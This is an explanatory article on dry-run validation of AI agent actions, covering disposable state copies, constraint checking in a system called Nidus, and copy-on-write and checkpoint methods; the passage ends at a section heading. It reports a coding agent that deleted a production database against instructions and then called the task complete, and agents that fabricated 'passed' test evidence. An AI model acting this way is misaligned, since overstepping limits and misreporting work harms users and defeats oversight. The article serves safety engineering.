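# Dry-run validation of agent actions: testing a change on a copy of the state and reporting which constraints conflict

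## What a dry run for an agent is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, running commands, updating databases and reconfiguring servers. A dry run shows what such a change would do before it is made to the real system. Software copies whatever the agent wants to change, applies the change to the copy, runs the tests there, deletes the copy and sends the agent the result. If the change broke a rule, a good result also lists the rules that cannot all hold if the change is made, so that the agent can propose a better change.

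The *state* is everything the change could alter and the tests could read: files, records, configuration, and running processes. A *proposal* is a concrete change that the agent has put forward but that has not yet taken effect. The *disposable copy* is the duplicate of the state on which the dry run tests the proposal. A *constraint* is a condition that every accepted state must satisfy, and a *check* is the program that tests it. The *verdict* is the result of the dry run: pass, fail, or undetermined. It may be undetermined because a check crashed or ran out of time, for example. To *commit* a proposal is to apply it to the real state; a pass does not by itself commit anything. A *side effect* is any lasting change that a dry run causes outside the disposable copy, such as a real e-mail sent by a test suite.

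### A running example

A service runs as *r* replicas (identical instances that share the load), each with *m* gigabytes of memory, all in one region. Both *r* and *m* are whole numbers, and *m* is between 1 and 8. Currently, *r* = 2, *m* = 4 and the region is eu-1. The agent proposes two edits at once. E1 sets *r* to 3, and E2 moves the service to eu-2. The service must satisfy four constraints.

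| Constraint | Present state (r = 2, m = 4, eu-1) | Disposable copy after E1 and E2 (r = 3, m = 4, eu-2) |
|---|---|---|
| R1: m is at least 4 | true | true |
| R2: r × m is at most 10 | true (8) | false (12) |
| R3: r is at most 5 | true | true |
| R4: the region is eu-1 | true | false |

The verdict is fail, and the false constraints are R2 and R4. That list is correct but can mislead. An agent that sees only R2 might cut m to 3, since 3 × 3 is 9, and would then break R1. E1, R1 and R2 cannot all hold, because three replicas with at least 4 gigabytes each need at least 12, and no choice of m helps. E2 conflicts with R4 alone. When the engineering system in *Nidus* (2026) rejects a change, it returns sets of this kind, which contain only the conditions needed to produce the conflict.

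Anyone can check this example on paper. A copy is worth making when nobody has written down what the change will do, such as whether the third replica will start or whether the service can still reach its database from eu-2.

### Why an agent needs a place to fail

Agents propose an action, read the error, and try again, which is productive only as long as errors do little harm. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a user's production database, although the user had told it to make no destructive changes without permission, and then reported the task as complete. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026) point out in *RefineAct* that the prohibition existed only as text in the prompt, and that no mechanism compared the agent's command with it. On a disposable copy, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value, but a copy alone would not have stopped the agent from committing the deletion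 afterwards. Someone would also have needed to write a check, such as one that compares the number of customer records before and after.

RefineAct, a system that Batole and colleagues built to vet agents' actions, reviewed 1,081 proposed actions across 144 tasks. It approved 50.7% outright, asked the user to confirm 21.4%, sent 27.0% back for revision and rejected 0.9%. Most of the faults were steps in the wrong order. When told which step was missing, the agents produced an acceptable action within three attempts in 198 of 292 cases (68%). The rate was 95% for software development tasks and 51% for smart-home and other physical devices. Some of the faults may have been errors in the plans the system used to judge the actions, since a language model wrote those plans. Even so, an agent that has to revise about a quarter of its actions should not try them first on a production system.

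### Four other safeguards

RefineAct checks each action against rules, without using a copy of the state or running the action on trial. A language model first translates the user's instruction into a goal and constraints in Prolog, a logic programming language. A second model call breaks the goal into steps, each with a precondition and a postcondition, and lists dangerous text patterns, such as a command that deletes a whole disk. When the agent proposes an action, the Prolog engine searches it for those patterns and checks whether earlier steps have established its precondition.

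With verification, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39% on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools. Helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average task time rose from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds. However, the paper names GPT-o1 in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another as the model that drove the agent. If the stronger model ran only in the verified condition, it accounts for some of the improvement. After three failed revisions, the agent may also take its last proposed action anyway, so the system does not block every action that fails verification.

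This method differs from a dry run in where it gets its facts. After approving an action, RefineAct records the postcondition declared in the plan, regardless of what the tool actually did. The paper's example is an instruction to send Alice $500 if the balance exceeds $1,000. The resulting plan makes the transfer wait until the balance is *known* and the user has confirmed, but no step compares the balance with $1,000. In the running example, a rule could stop E2 using only the text of the edit, but stopping E1 requires the value of m, which is 4 and which a dry run reads from the copy.

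Another option is to have a language model predict what the agent would observe after an action, without executing the action. *MLE-World* (2026) calls such a model a language world model. It needs no copy, so it is useful where nobody can make one, as with another company's website. But the predictions are often wrong. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined the turns in which a model working in a command-line terminal explicitly predicted the next state. The predictions were right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after training meant to improve them.

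In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that uses such predictions to block an action when the forecast looks risky. On digital workflows, the gate improved adherence to safety boundaries by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four models tested, but task completion fell for three of them. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe fell for three of the four. The gate also increased the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used per digital task from 135,000 to about 850,000. Forecasts further ahead tended to miss more risks.

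In one arm of that study, with the model Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecast with the actual result of executing the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Safety adherence was 84.7, against 85.1 with forecasts, and task completion was 78.3, against 82.4. Knowing the true outcome of an action was no better than forecasting it, at least for this model on these tasks. Adherence is a crude measure, however. When the researchers inverted the content of the forecasts, completion fell to 13.7 while adherence rose to 90.1, presumably because an agent that gets little done also breaks few rules. The sandbox also tested one action at a time, and some violations came later in the run. A dry run of a whole proposal would cover more of the sequence, but the experiment did not try that.

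Agents can also act on the real state and undo the change if it goes badly. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it composes a workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS works in short transactions and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep each one or have an "undo agent" revert it.

Not every action can be undone. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), the earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the actor already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition means that disclosure can't be undone, since people who have read a public message still know what it said after it is deleted. Similarly, if E2 has moved customers' data to eu-2, moving the service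 back does not undo the transfer.

Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved snapshot brought back the original bytes but erased what a colleague had written in the meantime. Merging the versions kept the colleague's text when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database, dropping the table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. A properly isolated copy avoids both problems, since nobody else reads it or writes to it. Undoing has the advantage of responding to what really happened, whereas a copy may behave differently from the original. The two methods work well together, with a dry run before the commit and an undo procedure in case the dry run was wrong.

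The most familiar safeguard is to ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files, until Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as the reason that users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from a test that Anthropic ran, recounted by the software vendor Hyrax, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automatic classifier caught 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic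 has a commercial interest in the comparison, but one would expect people to become less attentive as they answer more prompts.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's *plans*, so people do seem to exercise judgment when they have something substantial to judge. A failed verdict that names the conflict would give them such a decision, because the person responsible for the service has to decide whether a good reason justifies an exception to R4, which neither the agent nor a test on the copy can settle.

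### Where the practice comes from

Database researchers built something close to a dry run in 1983. *An Implementation of Hypothetical Relations*, by Woodfill and Stonebraker, gives the example of a university financial officer who wants to know whether her accounts would balance if the salaries of senior employees fell by 20%. Copying the database would be slow and take up a lot of disk space. Instead, she can update a hypothetical relation, a version of a table that stores only her changes and leaves the real table as it was. Woodfill and Stonebraker also suggested using hypothetical relations to debug programs against live data. *AutoAdmin “What-if” Index Analysis Utility*, by Chaudhuri and Narasayya (1998), describes a Microsoft SQL Server tool for testing indexes, the auxiliary structures that speed up database queries. Building an index just to see whether it helps is slow, and changing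 the indexes of a live database can slow down everyone else's queries. The tool creates only the statistics that the index would have, from a sample of the table. The query optimizer, the component that chooses how to execute a query, then estimates how much work the query would take if the index existed, without running it. Chaudhuri and Narasayya objected to Stonebraker's earlier work on hypothetical databases because it relied on actual execution, which takes a lot of computation. They also gave a good reason to trust the estimate, which is that the optimizer determines whether an index is used at all. Few of the changes that agents make can be tested by consulting a component that itself determines the result.

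The name comes from a separate tradition, the preview commands of programming and infrastructure tools. Feldman's *Make* (1978) describes a program that rebuilds software after a change and has an option, "-n", that prints the commands without executing them. GNU's *Instead of Executing the Commands*, from the manual of a later version, lists the same option under the name "dry-run". In July 2014 HashiCorp released Terraform, which sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written description, and presented it as the first tool of its kind to offer execution plans. The plan command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the description and lists the changes needed to make them match. AWS (2016) added change sets to CloudFormation, its own infrastructure tool, so that users could see the specific changes before submitting them. The container manager Kubernetes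 also has a dry-run mode. Terraform and CloudFormation compute their previews without carrying out the change on a copy, which limits what the previews can contain. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* notes that CloudFormation can determine some values only after it executes the change, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made between planning and execution can alter the final effect. For the running example, a bare preview would list r going from 2 to 3 and the region from eu-1 to eu-2, but the reader would still have to work out whether the result satisfies R2.

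## The loop from proposal to verdict in one system, Nidus

Nidus tests the changed state against a set of rules and reports which ones fail, a check that a Terraform plan leaves to the reader. Gorinevski, who described the system in April 2026, built it to keep software projects in order when AI agents do most of the work. Agents from three model families (Claude, Gemini and Codex) built Nidus itself, a system of about 100,000 lines, while working under its rules.

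The state Nidus protects is a project specification, a structured document that lists the project's requirements, its design, the features that agents are to build, and evidence that tests have passed. It refers to source code and test files by their paths. Gorinevski calls the constraints *proof obligations*, although agents do not have to write any proofs. An obligation is a condition on the document that software can evaluate. For example, if someone has dispatched work on a feature, an agent must have claimed that feature. The main project had 461 features, 873 requirements and 238 obligations.

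A project can also inherit obligations from shared rule libraries called guidebooks. Gorinevski's organisation has twelve, with 128 constraints covering subjects from copyright notices to the EU AI Act. In one project that imported two guidebooks, Nidus rejected a delivery because it listed no tests, although the project itself had never defined such a rule.

### One proposal, step by step

In Gorinevski's example, an agent adds a requirement that has no trace, which is a recorded link to the part of the project meant to fulfil it. Under an obligation named "traceability-complete", every requirement must have a trace. The agent submits the change to a tool called what_if, and the dry run goes as follows.

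1. Nidus makes a copy of the specification in memory.
2. It adds the new requirement to the copy.
3. It evaluates the obligations on the copy and finds that traceability-complete is false.
4. It discards the copy and returns a fail, together with the obligation responsible.

The agent can then add a trace to its proposal and call what_if again. If this version passes, the agent submits it through commit_change_set, which verifies the change once more and saves it. The real specification stays unchanged until then.

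Dry runs are easier in Nidus than in a tool that has to copy a database or a cloud deployment. Its whole state is one document, and its obligations only read that document, so evaluating them cannot send an e-mail or restart a server. But a pass shows only that the document satisfies the obligations. In the running example, an obligation could compare r × m with 10, but it could not test whether the third replica starts.

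Nidus tests whether the program works in a separate step from what_if. The specification stores the results as evidence that the obligations can use. Agents exploited this by fabricating evidence. Gorinevski counted 78 such incidents, including one in which an agent recorded a status of "passed" for features it had never tested. An obligation that only checks whether evidence exists would accept that entry in a dry run or a commit.

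Nidus now has a tool that runs the tests and submits the evidence in one step. The server adds a hash (a short fingerprint) of the test files, and an obligation rejects evidence that lacks a hash or comes from an unregistered source. This defence relies on the program that runs the tests to report their actual results. The hash also doesn't show whether the tests are any good.

### What a rejected commit costs the agent

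An agent could submit its change without calling what_if, and the specification would be just as safe, because Nidus refuses to save a change that breaks an obligation. However, each rejected commit adds to the agent's *friction score*, a sum of its failures weighted by the kind of obligation it broke. Nidus uses the agent's recent record to place it in a trust tier, and an agent in a low tier has fewer features to choose from. Gorinevski presents this as a way to move agents to work where they are more likely to succeed, much as ants abandon an unproductive trail.

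Nidus logged 125 friction events across 25 agent sessions. Seven sessions fell to the "restricted" tier, and the session with the most friction, 36 events, could no longer claim features. Of the 47 events from Gemini sessions, 44 were rejections, whereas Codex sessions had proportionally more abandoned tasks. These figures are weak evidence of which models make more mistakes, because a failed what_if call adds no friction. An agent that makes many errors but tries every change with what_if first can have a better score than one that makes few errors but submits its changes directly.

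Gorinevski's description of what_if as carrying zero risk is true of the saved specification and the friction score. Each call still takes time and tokens, and an agent can still commit a harmful change that every obligation allows. Another agent may also alter the specification between the dry run and the commit, so Nidus verifies again at the commit.

### What the agent learns from a failure

A set of constraints is *unsatisfiable* if no choice of values makes all of them true. An *unsat core* is a subset that is unsatisfiable by itself, and it is a *minimal core* if removing any one member would make the rest satisfiable. In the running example, E1, R1 and R2 form a minimal core if the edit r = 3 counts as a constraint. If any one of the three is removed, some value of m satisfies the other two.

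Gorinevski writes that Nidus returns a minimal core of obligations whenever verification fails. This seems inconsistent with the account of how the checks run. Every check on the commit path evaluates obligations on values that the specification has already fixed (*ground evaluation*), without using a constraint solver. Each obligation is therefore either true or false. A false one contradicts the state by itself, so it is already a minimal core with one member and no minimisation is needed.

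For the running example, a checker of this sort would return R2 and R4. It would not find the conflict between E1, R1 and R2, because m is 4 in the copy, which makes R1 true. Finding that conflict requires a solver, which can consider other values of m. So an agent using Nidus probably receives a list of failed obligations with some explanation. Nidus also offers repair templates, which show a concrete fix in the specification's own notation.

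That can be good feedback. One of Gorinevski's agents was designing circuits for programmable chips and kept skipping the preliminary checks, and each failed run wasted $100 to $150 of cloud computing. Gorinevski turned the written procedure into an obligation that requires evidence from each check in order. An agent that skips one now gets the message "feature FEAT-X gate FI-1 requires FI-0c to pass first". This specifies the next step, so a solver could add little.

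A list of failures is less helpful when the fix for one obligation breaks another, as with R2 and R1. If dry runs use few resources, an agent can alternate between the two fixes a few times, but it might never learn that the current rules make three replicas impossible.

Nidus used to run Z3, a widely used constraint solver, for every combination of feature and constraint. Gorinevski reports that this used 160 gigabytes of memory and crashed the server process four times. Z3 now runs only when a person writes, imports or combines guidebooks, to check that the rules in them can all hold together. Constraints R1 to R4 would pass that test, since the present state satisfies all four, but passing would give no information about E1. The claim about minimal cores may be left over from the earlier design.

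Even a solver does not guarantee a minimal core. Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, in *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, noted that Z3 and several similar solvers produce a core without trying to minimise it. (SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, is the problem of finding values that satisfy logical formulas involving, for example, arithmetic.) Z3 users can now switch minimisation on, but Z3's *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs* warns that it is off by default and takes more computation.

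### How long the checks take

Gorinevski timed the main project on an M4 Mac Studio, a desktop computer. The times include the round trip to the server process.

| Operation | Time | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ping | 1 ms | confirms that the server process is running |
| read_system | 173 ms | reads the full specification and its traces |
| precommit-check | 493 ms | checks only the sections that the change touches |
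| artifact_health | about 2 s | evaluates all 238 obligations and computes a health score |
| commit_change_set | 2 to 5 s | verifies the change, saves it and records it in the version history |

There is no timing figure for what_if. If it evaluates every obligation, as Gorinevski describes, it should take about as long as the full check, which takes 2 seconds. If it uses the same shortcut as the precommit check, it could take half a second. Either is short compared with the time a language model usually needs to work out a change, so the delay is unlikely to discourage agents from using it.

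Elsewhere Gorinevski says direct evaluation takes under a millisecond, which is hard to reconcile with the 493 milliseconds for the incremental check. The lower figure may refer to a single obligation, with the rest of the time spent reading and preparing the specification, but an agent has to wait for the whole operation either way.

The incremental check saves time by using a map from each section of the specification to the kinds of obligation that a change there could break. If a change touches only features, for instance, the check skips obligations unrelated to features. If the map omits a dependency, the incremental check can pass a change that the full check would fail. Gorinevski expects the time for both checks to grow in proportion to the number of obligations, but the published timings cover only one project size.

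Memory was a tighter limit than time. Each connected agent originally loaded its own 926-megabyte copy of the Nidus code, so a server with 4 gigabytes of memory could support about three agents. Gorinevski replaced these copies with 15-megabyte relays that pass requests to one shared process, which raised the limit to about 60 agents.

### How many bad changes the obligations catch

The main experiment tested whether Nidus detects missing elements. In a sandbox project with 49 removable elements, Gorinevski tried to remove each one through commit_change_set. Nidus rejected 32 of the 49 removals, or 65%.

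| Elements removed | Removals rejected | Obligation that caught them |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 11 of 11 | traceability-complete |
| Components | 6 of 6 | connector-integrity |
| Design elements | 6 of 6 | feature-scope-valid |
| Requirements | 9 of 11 | feature-scope-valid |
| Connectors | 0 of 5 | none |
| Proof obligations | 0 of 10 | none |

Nidus seems to catch a removal when another part of the specification depends on the removed element. For example, removing a component leaves dangling any connector that linked it to another component, so connector-integrity fails. But nothing in the sandbox depended on the connectors, and an agent could delete all five. Probably no feature referred to the two requirements that Nidus missed.

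The 65% average is not very informative because it depends on how many elements of each type the sandbox contained. The ten obligations were unprotected because the sandbox lacked the setting that marks them as immutable in the main project. Excluding them, the rate is 32 of 39, or 82%. Gorinevski also added an obligation to protect connectors after seeing the result. If it works for all five connectors, the rate rises to 37 of 39, but that would partly reflect fitting the rules to the test.

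The experiment did not test elements that are present but wrong, such as a trace that links a requirement to an irrelevant test. A larger study, *SWE-Proof* (2026), tested for subtler faults. It describes a benchmark in which language models resolve real software issues and a verifier checks their proofs. To check whether the formal specifications were strict enough, the researchers made single small changes to correct reference programs and ran the verifier on the results. It rejected 25,163 of 25,457 altered programs, or about 99%. It also rejected all 1,709 counterparts of the code from before the bug fixes.

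The two rates are not directly comparable, since *SWE-Proof* tested formal specifications of program behaviour and Nidus mostly checks whether project records are complete and consistent. The benchmark also set a minimum rejection rate of 80% for its specifications. Still, its method would suit Nidus well. One could redirect traces, swap test paths or reword requirements, and count how many of these changes pass. A change that passes shows that the specification does not distinguish the changed version from the original, which *SWE-Proof* points out is only sometimes a real weakness.

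Catching every departure from the specification would not be enough if the specification were wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of security software written by AI agents, gives an example from FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. One routine always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The program met all its proof obligations, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

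### Whether what_if helps agents

None of these experiments measured the benefit of the dry run. The removal study used the commit tool, so it tested the obligations, which are the same whether or not an agent calls what_if first. Gorinevski reports that agents from all three model families produced accepted work in their first session, and credits the feedback from rejections with narrowing what they had to try. But there was no comparison group. Capable agents might have done just as well with only a pass or fail result, or by submitting changes directly and reading the error messages.

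A fair test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without what_if, and compare the number of rejected commits, the time taken and the tokens used. Agents with the tool would probably have fewer commits rejected, since they could find their errors before committing. It is less clear whether they would finish sooner, because every successful change would go through verification at least twice.

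All the deployments were also internal to Gorinevski's organisation, and Gorinevski has applied for a patent on part of the system. Five projects inherit from the same guidebooks, which shows that the rules can be reused but not how an outside team would fare with them. Gorinevski lists replication on someone else's code as future work. For now, Nidus is good evidence that the loop can run quickly enough for everyday use on a fairly large specification, but weak evidence that it improves agents' work.

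### Trying out a new rule

Because obligations are part of the specification, an agent can propose a new one like any other change, and what_if can show whether the current specification satisfies it. A background process in Nidus also searches the record of friction for obligations that agents keep breaking. When the number of violations passes a threshold, the process drafts a new obligation, tests it with what_if and leaves it for an agent to commit. In one case, agents had been submitting features with nothing listed in their scope. Nidus drafted a rule that every delivered feature must list at least one requirement, one code path and one test path, and an agent committed it.

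Combining this process with friction-free dry runs has a drawback. If an agent repeatedly makes the same mistake but always catches it with what_if, the mistake adds no friction, and the background process presumably never detects the pattern. Recording failed dry runs separately, without penalising the agent, would solve this.

Trying out a rule matters more when it will be hard to remove. In another sandbox test, Gorinevski added an immutable obligation, submitted a requirement that violated it, and then tried to delete the obligation. Nidus accepted the obligation and blocked both later changes. It would presumably block the same changes even if the obligation were badly written.

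A rule may suit the present specification and still be too strict for normal work. Nidus therefore has a second tool, retroactive_verify, which evaluates a proposed rule on a chosen number of past states from the version history and labels it either "safe" or "over-constrained". A rule labelled "over-constrained" may still be right. For example, a rule against empty scopes should fail on past states that contain them, so someone has to look at the states the rule would have blocked and decide whether they were acceptable. The "safe" label covers only states the project has already been through. Gorinevski would also like to check every possible sequence of a few future changes, but has not yet done so.

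Cloud administrators can test access rules against past access attempts in a similar way. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* retrieves the attempts to access a project's resources over the last 90 days, evaluates them under both the current and proposed policies, and lists those whose outcome differs. Evaluating both policies separates the effect of the proposal from that of any policy changes made during those 90 days. This comparison is less necessary in Nidus because each saved state had already passed the obligations in force when an agent committed it.

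The simulator gives more information about what it cannot determine. It reports a result as unknown if, for example, the person running it lacks permission to read one of the policies involved, or if the policy grants a role only under certain conditions. It also lists permissions that it could not simulate. If there are more than 5,000 log entries, the simulation fails. Someone who needs access only once a year may not appear in a 90-day log, so the simulator could miss that person's loss of access.

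Another option is to switch the rule on without enforcing it. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes how to do this on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software in containers. An administrator sets a new constraint to "dryrun", and the software lists everything in the cluster that already violates it but blocks nothing. In the documentation's example, a constraint requires every namespace (a named division of the cluster) to carry a certain label, and the software finds two that do not. This requires no copy because evaluating the constraint changes nothing in the cluster. The administrator can also have the software log new requests that violate the constraint, to see how the rule would affect new work. Under a stricter setting, "warn", the software still allows these requests but shows the person making them what is wrong.

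## Making the disposable copy

Applying a proposal changes the state, unlike trying out a rule, so a dry run needs a copy. Nidus only has to duplicate one document, but most agents change a mix of files, databases and running programs, so someone has to decide what to copy.

### Deciding what to copy

The copy must contain everything the proposal writes and everything the checks read. One can work this out in four steps.

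1. List what the proposal writes. For E1 and E2, this is the number of replicas and the region in the service's configuration.
2. List what the checks read. R1 to R4 read only r, m and the region. A check that the third replica starts also reads the program, its libraries and whatever it loads at startup.
3. Follow the connections. If a program in the copy has an open file or a database connection, the copy needs that file or database too.
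4. Note what nobody can copy, such as another company's service. A check that depends on it needs a substitute, or its result is undetermined.

Three values are therefore enough to test R1 to R4, but testing whether the replica starts may take most of a machine.

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when an agent copies only part of the state. In its example, an agent working in Python has inspected the layout of a database's tables and wants to try alternatives. If it copies only the database, Python still holds outdated information about the tables. If it copies only the Python process, both processes write to the same database, so the trial changes reach the original's data. Copying everything avoids both errors but takes more time and storage.

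Copying is also easier when there is less state. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system for training software agents. The system runs each command to completion and forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running at the end of its turn, and a copy of the disk captures all the state. But the agent cannot keep a web server running between turns.

All parts of the copy must also come from the same moment. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that saves and restores an agent's environment. To save, the system waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the agent's processes, saves their memory and files, records which remote calls the agent has made, and unfreezes the processes. Without the freeze, a program could write to disk after Planarian had saved its memory but before it had saved the files,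 and the copy would show a state that never existed. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion time.

### Copy-on-write

Duplicating a 10-gigabyte workspace to test a one-line edit is wasteful. With *copy-on-write*, the copy shares the original's data and duplicates a piece only when something changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that does this for whole files. If a configuration file contains r = 2, a dry run of E1 would go as follows.

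1. BranchFS creates an empty directory for the branch's changes. It copies no files yet.
2. A program that reads the configuration in the branch gets the original file, with r = 2.
3. The agent sets r to 3. BranchFS copies the file into the branch's directory and makes the edit there.
4. Programs in the branch now read r = 3, while programs outside it still read r = 2.
5. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker called a tombstone, so that the original file does not reappear in the branch.
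6. To discard the branch, BranchFS deletes its directory.

A branch can have branches of its own. To find a file, BranchFS looks in the current branch, then in each of its ancestors, and finally in the original directory.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to the memory of running programs. The system, built at NVIDIA, marks each 4-kilobyte page of memory as read-only when it makes the copy. The first attempt to write to a shared page triggers a processor fault. The system then copies that page, makes the new one writable and lets the program continue. Later writes to the page run at full speed.

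Copying can take longer when the file system works in larger units. If an agent changes one byte of a 1-megabyte file, BranchFS copies the whole megabyte, whereas a file system that works on blocks copies about 4 kilobytes. In a 2026 talk, Wang and Zheng said the larger copy takes about 200 microseconds, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. Copying whole files would matter more for a database that keeps a huge table in one file.

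Copy-on-write saves less memory as the copies diverge. NVIDIA's system ran six copies of a chip-design session in 14.0 gigabytes of memory, compared with 50.1 for separate copies. After each copy had made some edits and run its checks, the six together used 40.9 gigabytes, compared with 62.4 for separate copies, so the saving fell from 72% to 34%.

### Six ways to make a copy

| Method | Captures | Misses | Create | Switch or return | Delete |
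|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-memory duplicate | one document or data structure | everything else | depends on size | immediate | immediate |
| Rolled-back transaction | changes in one database | files, processes, parallel versions | almost immediate | discards current work | roll back |
| Copy-on-write file branch | files in one directory tree | running processes | under 1 ms | open another directory | about 1 ms or less for small changes |
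| Process checkpoint | memory and open files | file contents, unless saved too | milliseconds to seconds | milliseconds to seconds | remove the saved image |
| Database branch | one database, including its table layout | files, processes | under a second to minutes | depends on design | may leave history behind |
| Virtual machine snapshot | a whole machine | other machines and services | about 1 s | about half a second | remove the saved image |

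A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database keeps or discards as a whole. For a dry run, the software opens a transaction, applies the proposal, runs the checks and rolls everything back. This was the fastest way to create a branch in the *BranchBench* tests (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), and it is often sufficient for testing one proposal. But only one version exists at a time, so going back to an earlier point discards the current work. A long transaction also forces the database to keep old row versions that it would otherwise clean up.

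A transaction runs on the live server, not on a separate copy, so its locks can make other users wait. Most databases also hide uncommitted changes from other connections, so a test suite that opens its own connection would test the old state and could pass even if the change is invalid.

To copy files, developers often make a plain copy or use Git. Git's "stash" command leaves out files that Git does not track, such as installed packages and build results. BranchFS captures those as well. It created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds whether the directory held 100 files or 10,000. Discarding a branch took 0.3 milliseconds after a 1-kilobyte change and 0.9 milliseconds after a 1-megabyte change.

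BranchFS read a large file at 1,655 megabytes per second, compared with 8,800 for the ordinary file system. A faster mode reached 7,236 but requires administrator privileges. BranchFS wrote slightly faster than the ordinary file system, but only because it does not force data onto the disk until the agent commits.

BranchFS is part of a larger design that Wang and Zheng call a *branch context*, which combines a file branch with a group of processes. An agent forks several branches from one state and explores a different solution in each. Once one branch commits, the others become invalid because the state they started from has changed. In a dry run, the agent would discard even a branch that passed validation.

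BranchFS blocks writes to the original while any branch exists. This keeps the state from changing during the test, but it also prevents anyone else from working on it, so BranchFS suits an agent's own workspace better than a shared production directory. Its isolation is also incomplete, because a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) may lead outside the branch, and a write through that link could change a real file.

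BranchFS does not control processes. To control them, Wang and Zheng proposed a new Linux kernel operation and have since built a prototype. It creates a branch in 61 to 70 microseconds, but the barrier that should stop one branch's processes from interfering with another's does not work yet.

### Copying running programs

A file branch cannot reproduce the data a running server holds in memory. Linux's built-in *fork* operation duplicates a process almost instantly through copy-on-write, but it copies only one of the process's threads (strands of execution), so a program that relies on several threads may crash or hang in the copy.

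CRIU, a widely used checkpoint tool, captures all the threads, the open files and the relationships between processes, but it writes the whole memory to disk and reads it back. Network connections may also be lost. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical interfaces, closes existing connections when it restores a checkpoint. It compares screenshots and task results before and after restoring, but according to the paper, matching results do not prove that the two states are equivalent.

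Newer systems avoid waiting for the disk. *TClone* (2026) describes a system that copies live desktop sessions by sharing memory and saves a durable checkpoint afterwards. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines fork with CRIU. While the agent waits for the language model to reply, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and keeps the duplicate frozen. It also freezes the current layer of changed files and puts an empty layer on top. To roll back, it returns to the old layers and forks the frozen process again. CRIU saves a backup in the background.

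Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with other methods on software repair tasks in which the agent often backtracked.

| Method | Save (ms) | Return (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| CRIU with a file copy | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 | 644 |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

DeltaBox took 9.29 milliseconds to return to an earlier state when it had already removed the frozen process and had to use the CRIU backup. Without any process checkpoint, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed, which in an average step was 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

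For an agent that saved its state after every step, saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. The difference would matter little for an agent that makes one dry run every few minutes.

DeltaBox gets part of this speed by copying less. The virtual machine systems snapshot the whole machine, while DeltaBox runs all branches inside one machine and protects only the files in the task's repository. If a proposal changes a system-wide setting, the change could carry over into the next dry run. The frozen processes also use memory, which grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when DeltaBox had no limit on how many it kept.

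Making even a single copy of a large program can be slow. In the NVIDIA tests, saving a chip-design session and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds, while copying the live session took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA also compared the results of copied and freshly started sessions of another design tool. The designs, lists of rule violations and verdicts on repairs all matched. This comparison is useful because it tests whether the copy gives the right answer, although only for one tool.

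In June 2026 DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, released StateFork, which gives agents one set of commands for saving and restoring state, regardless of the underlying method. The group also released its own method, Waypoint, which saves files, processes and the terminal session. Saving the session matters because a command often depends on earlier ones that changed the current directory or set a variable. In earlier tests by Ang, Huang and colleagues, what appears to be a previous version of Waypoint saved 1 gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for CRIU with the container tool Podman.

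DAPLab ran the same search algorithm with several of these methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. As a baseline, the agent attempted each task 20 times from the beginning, and the best attempts solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Restoring only files gave a similar result. Restoring files and process memory but not the terminal did worse, which DAPLab attributes to slower checkpoints and to agents being confused by the missing session. With Waypoint, the agent matched the baseline in under 10 minutes and then exceeded it. The test does not separate the effects of speed and completeness, but it suggests that a partly restored session can be worse than a fresh start.

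### Database branches and BranchBench

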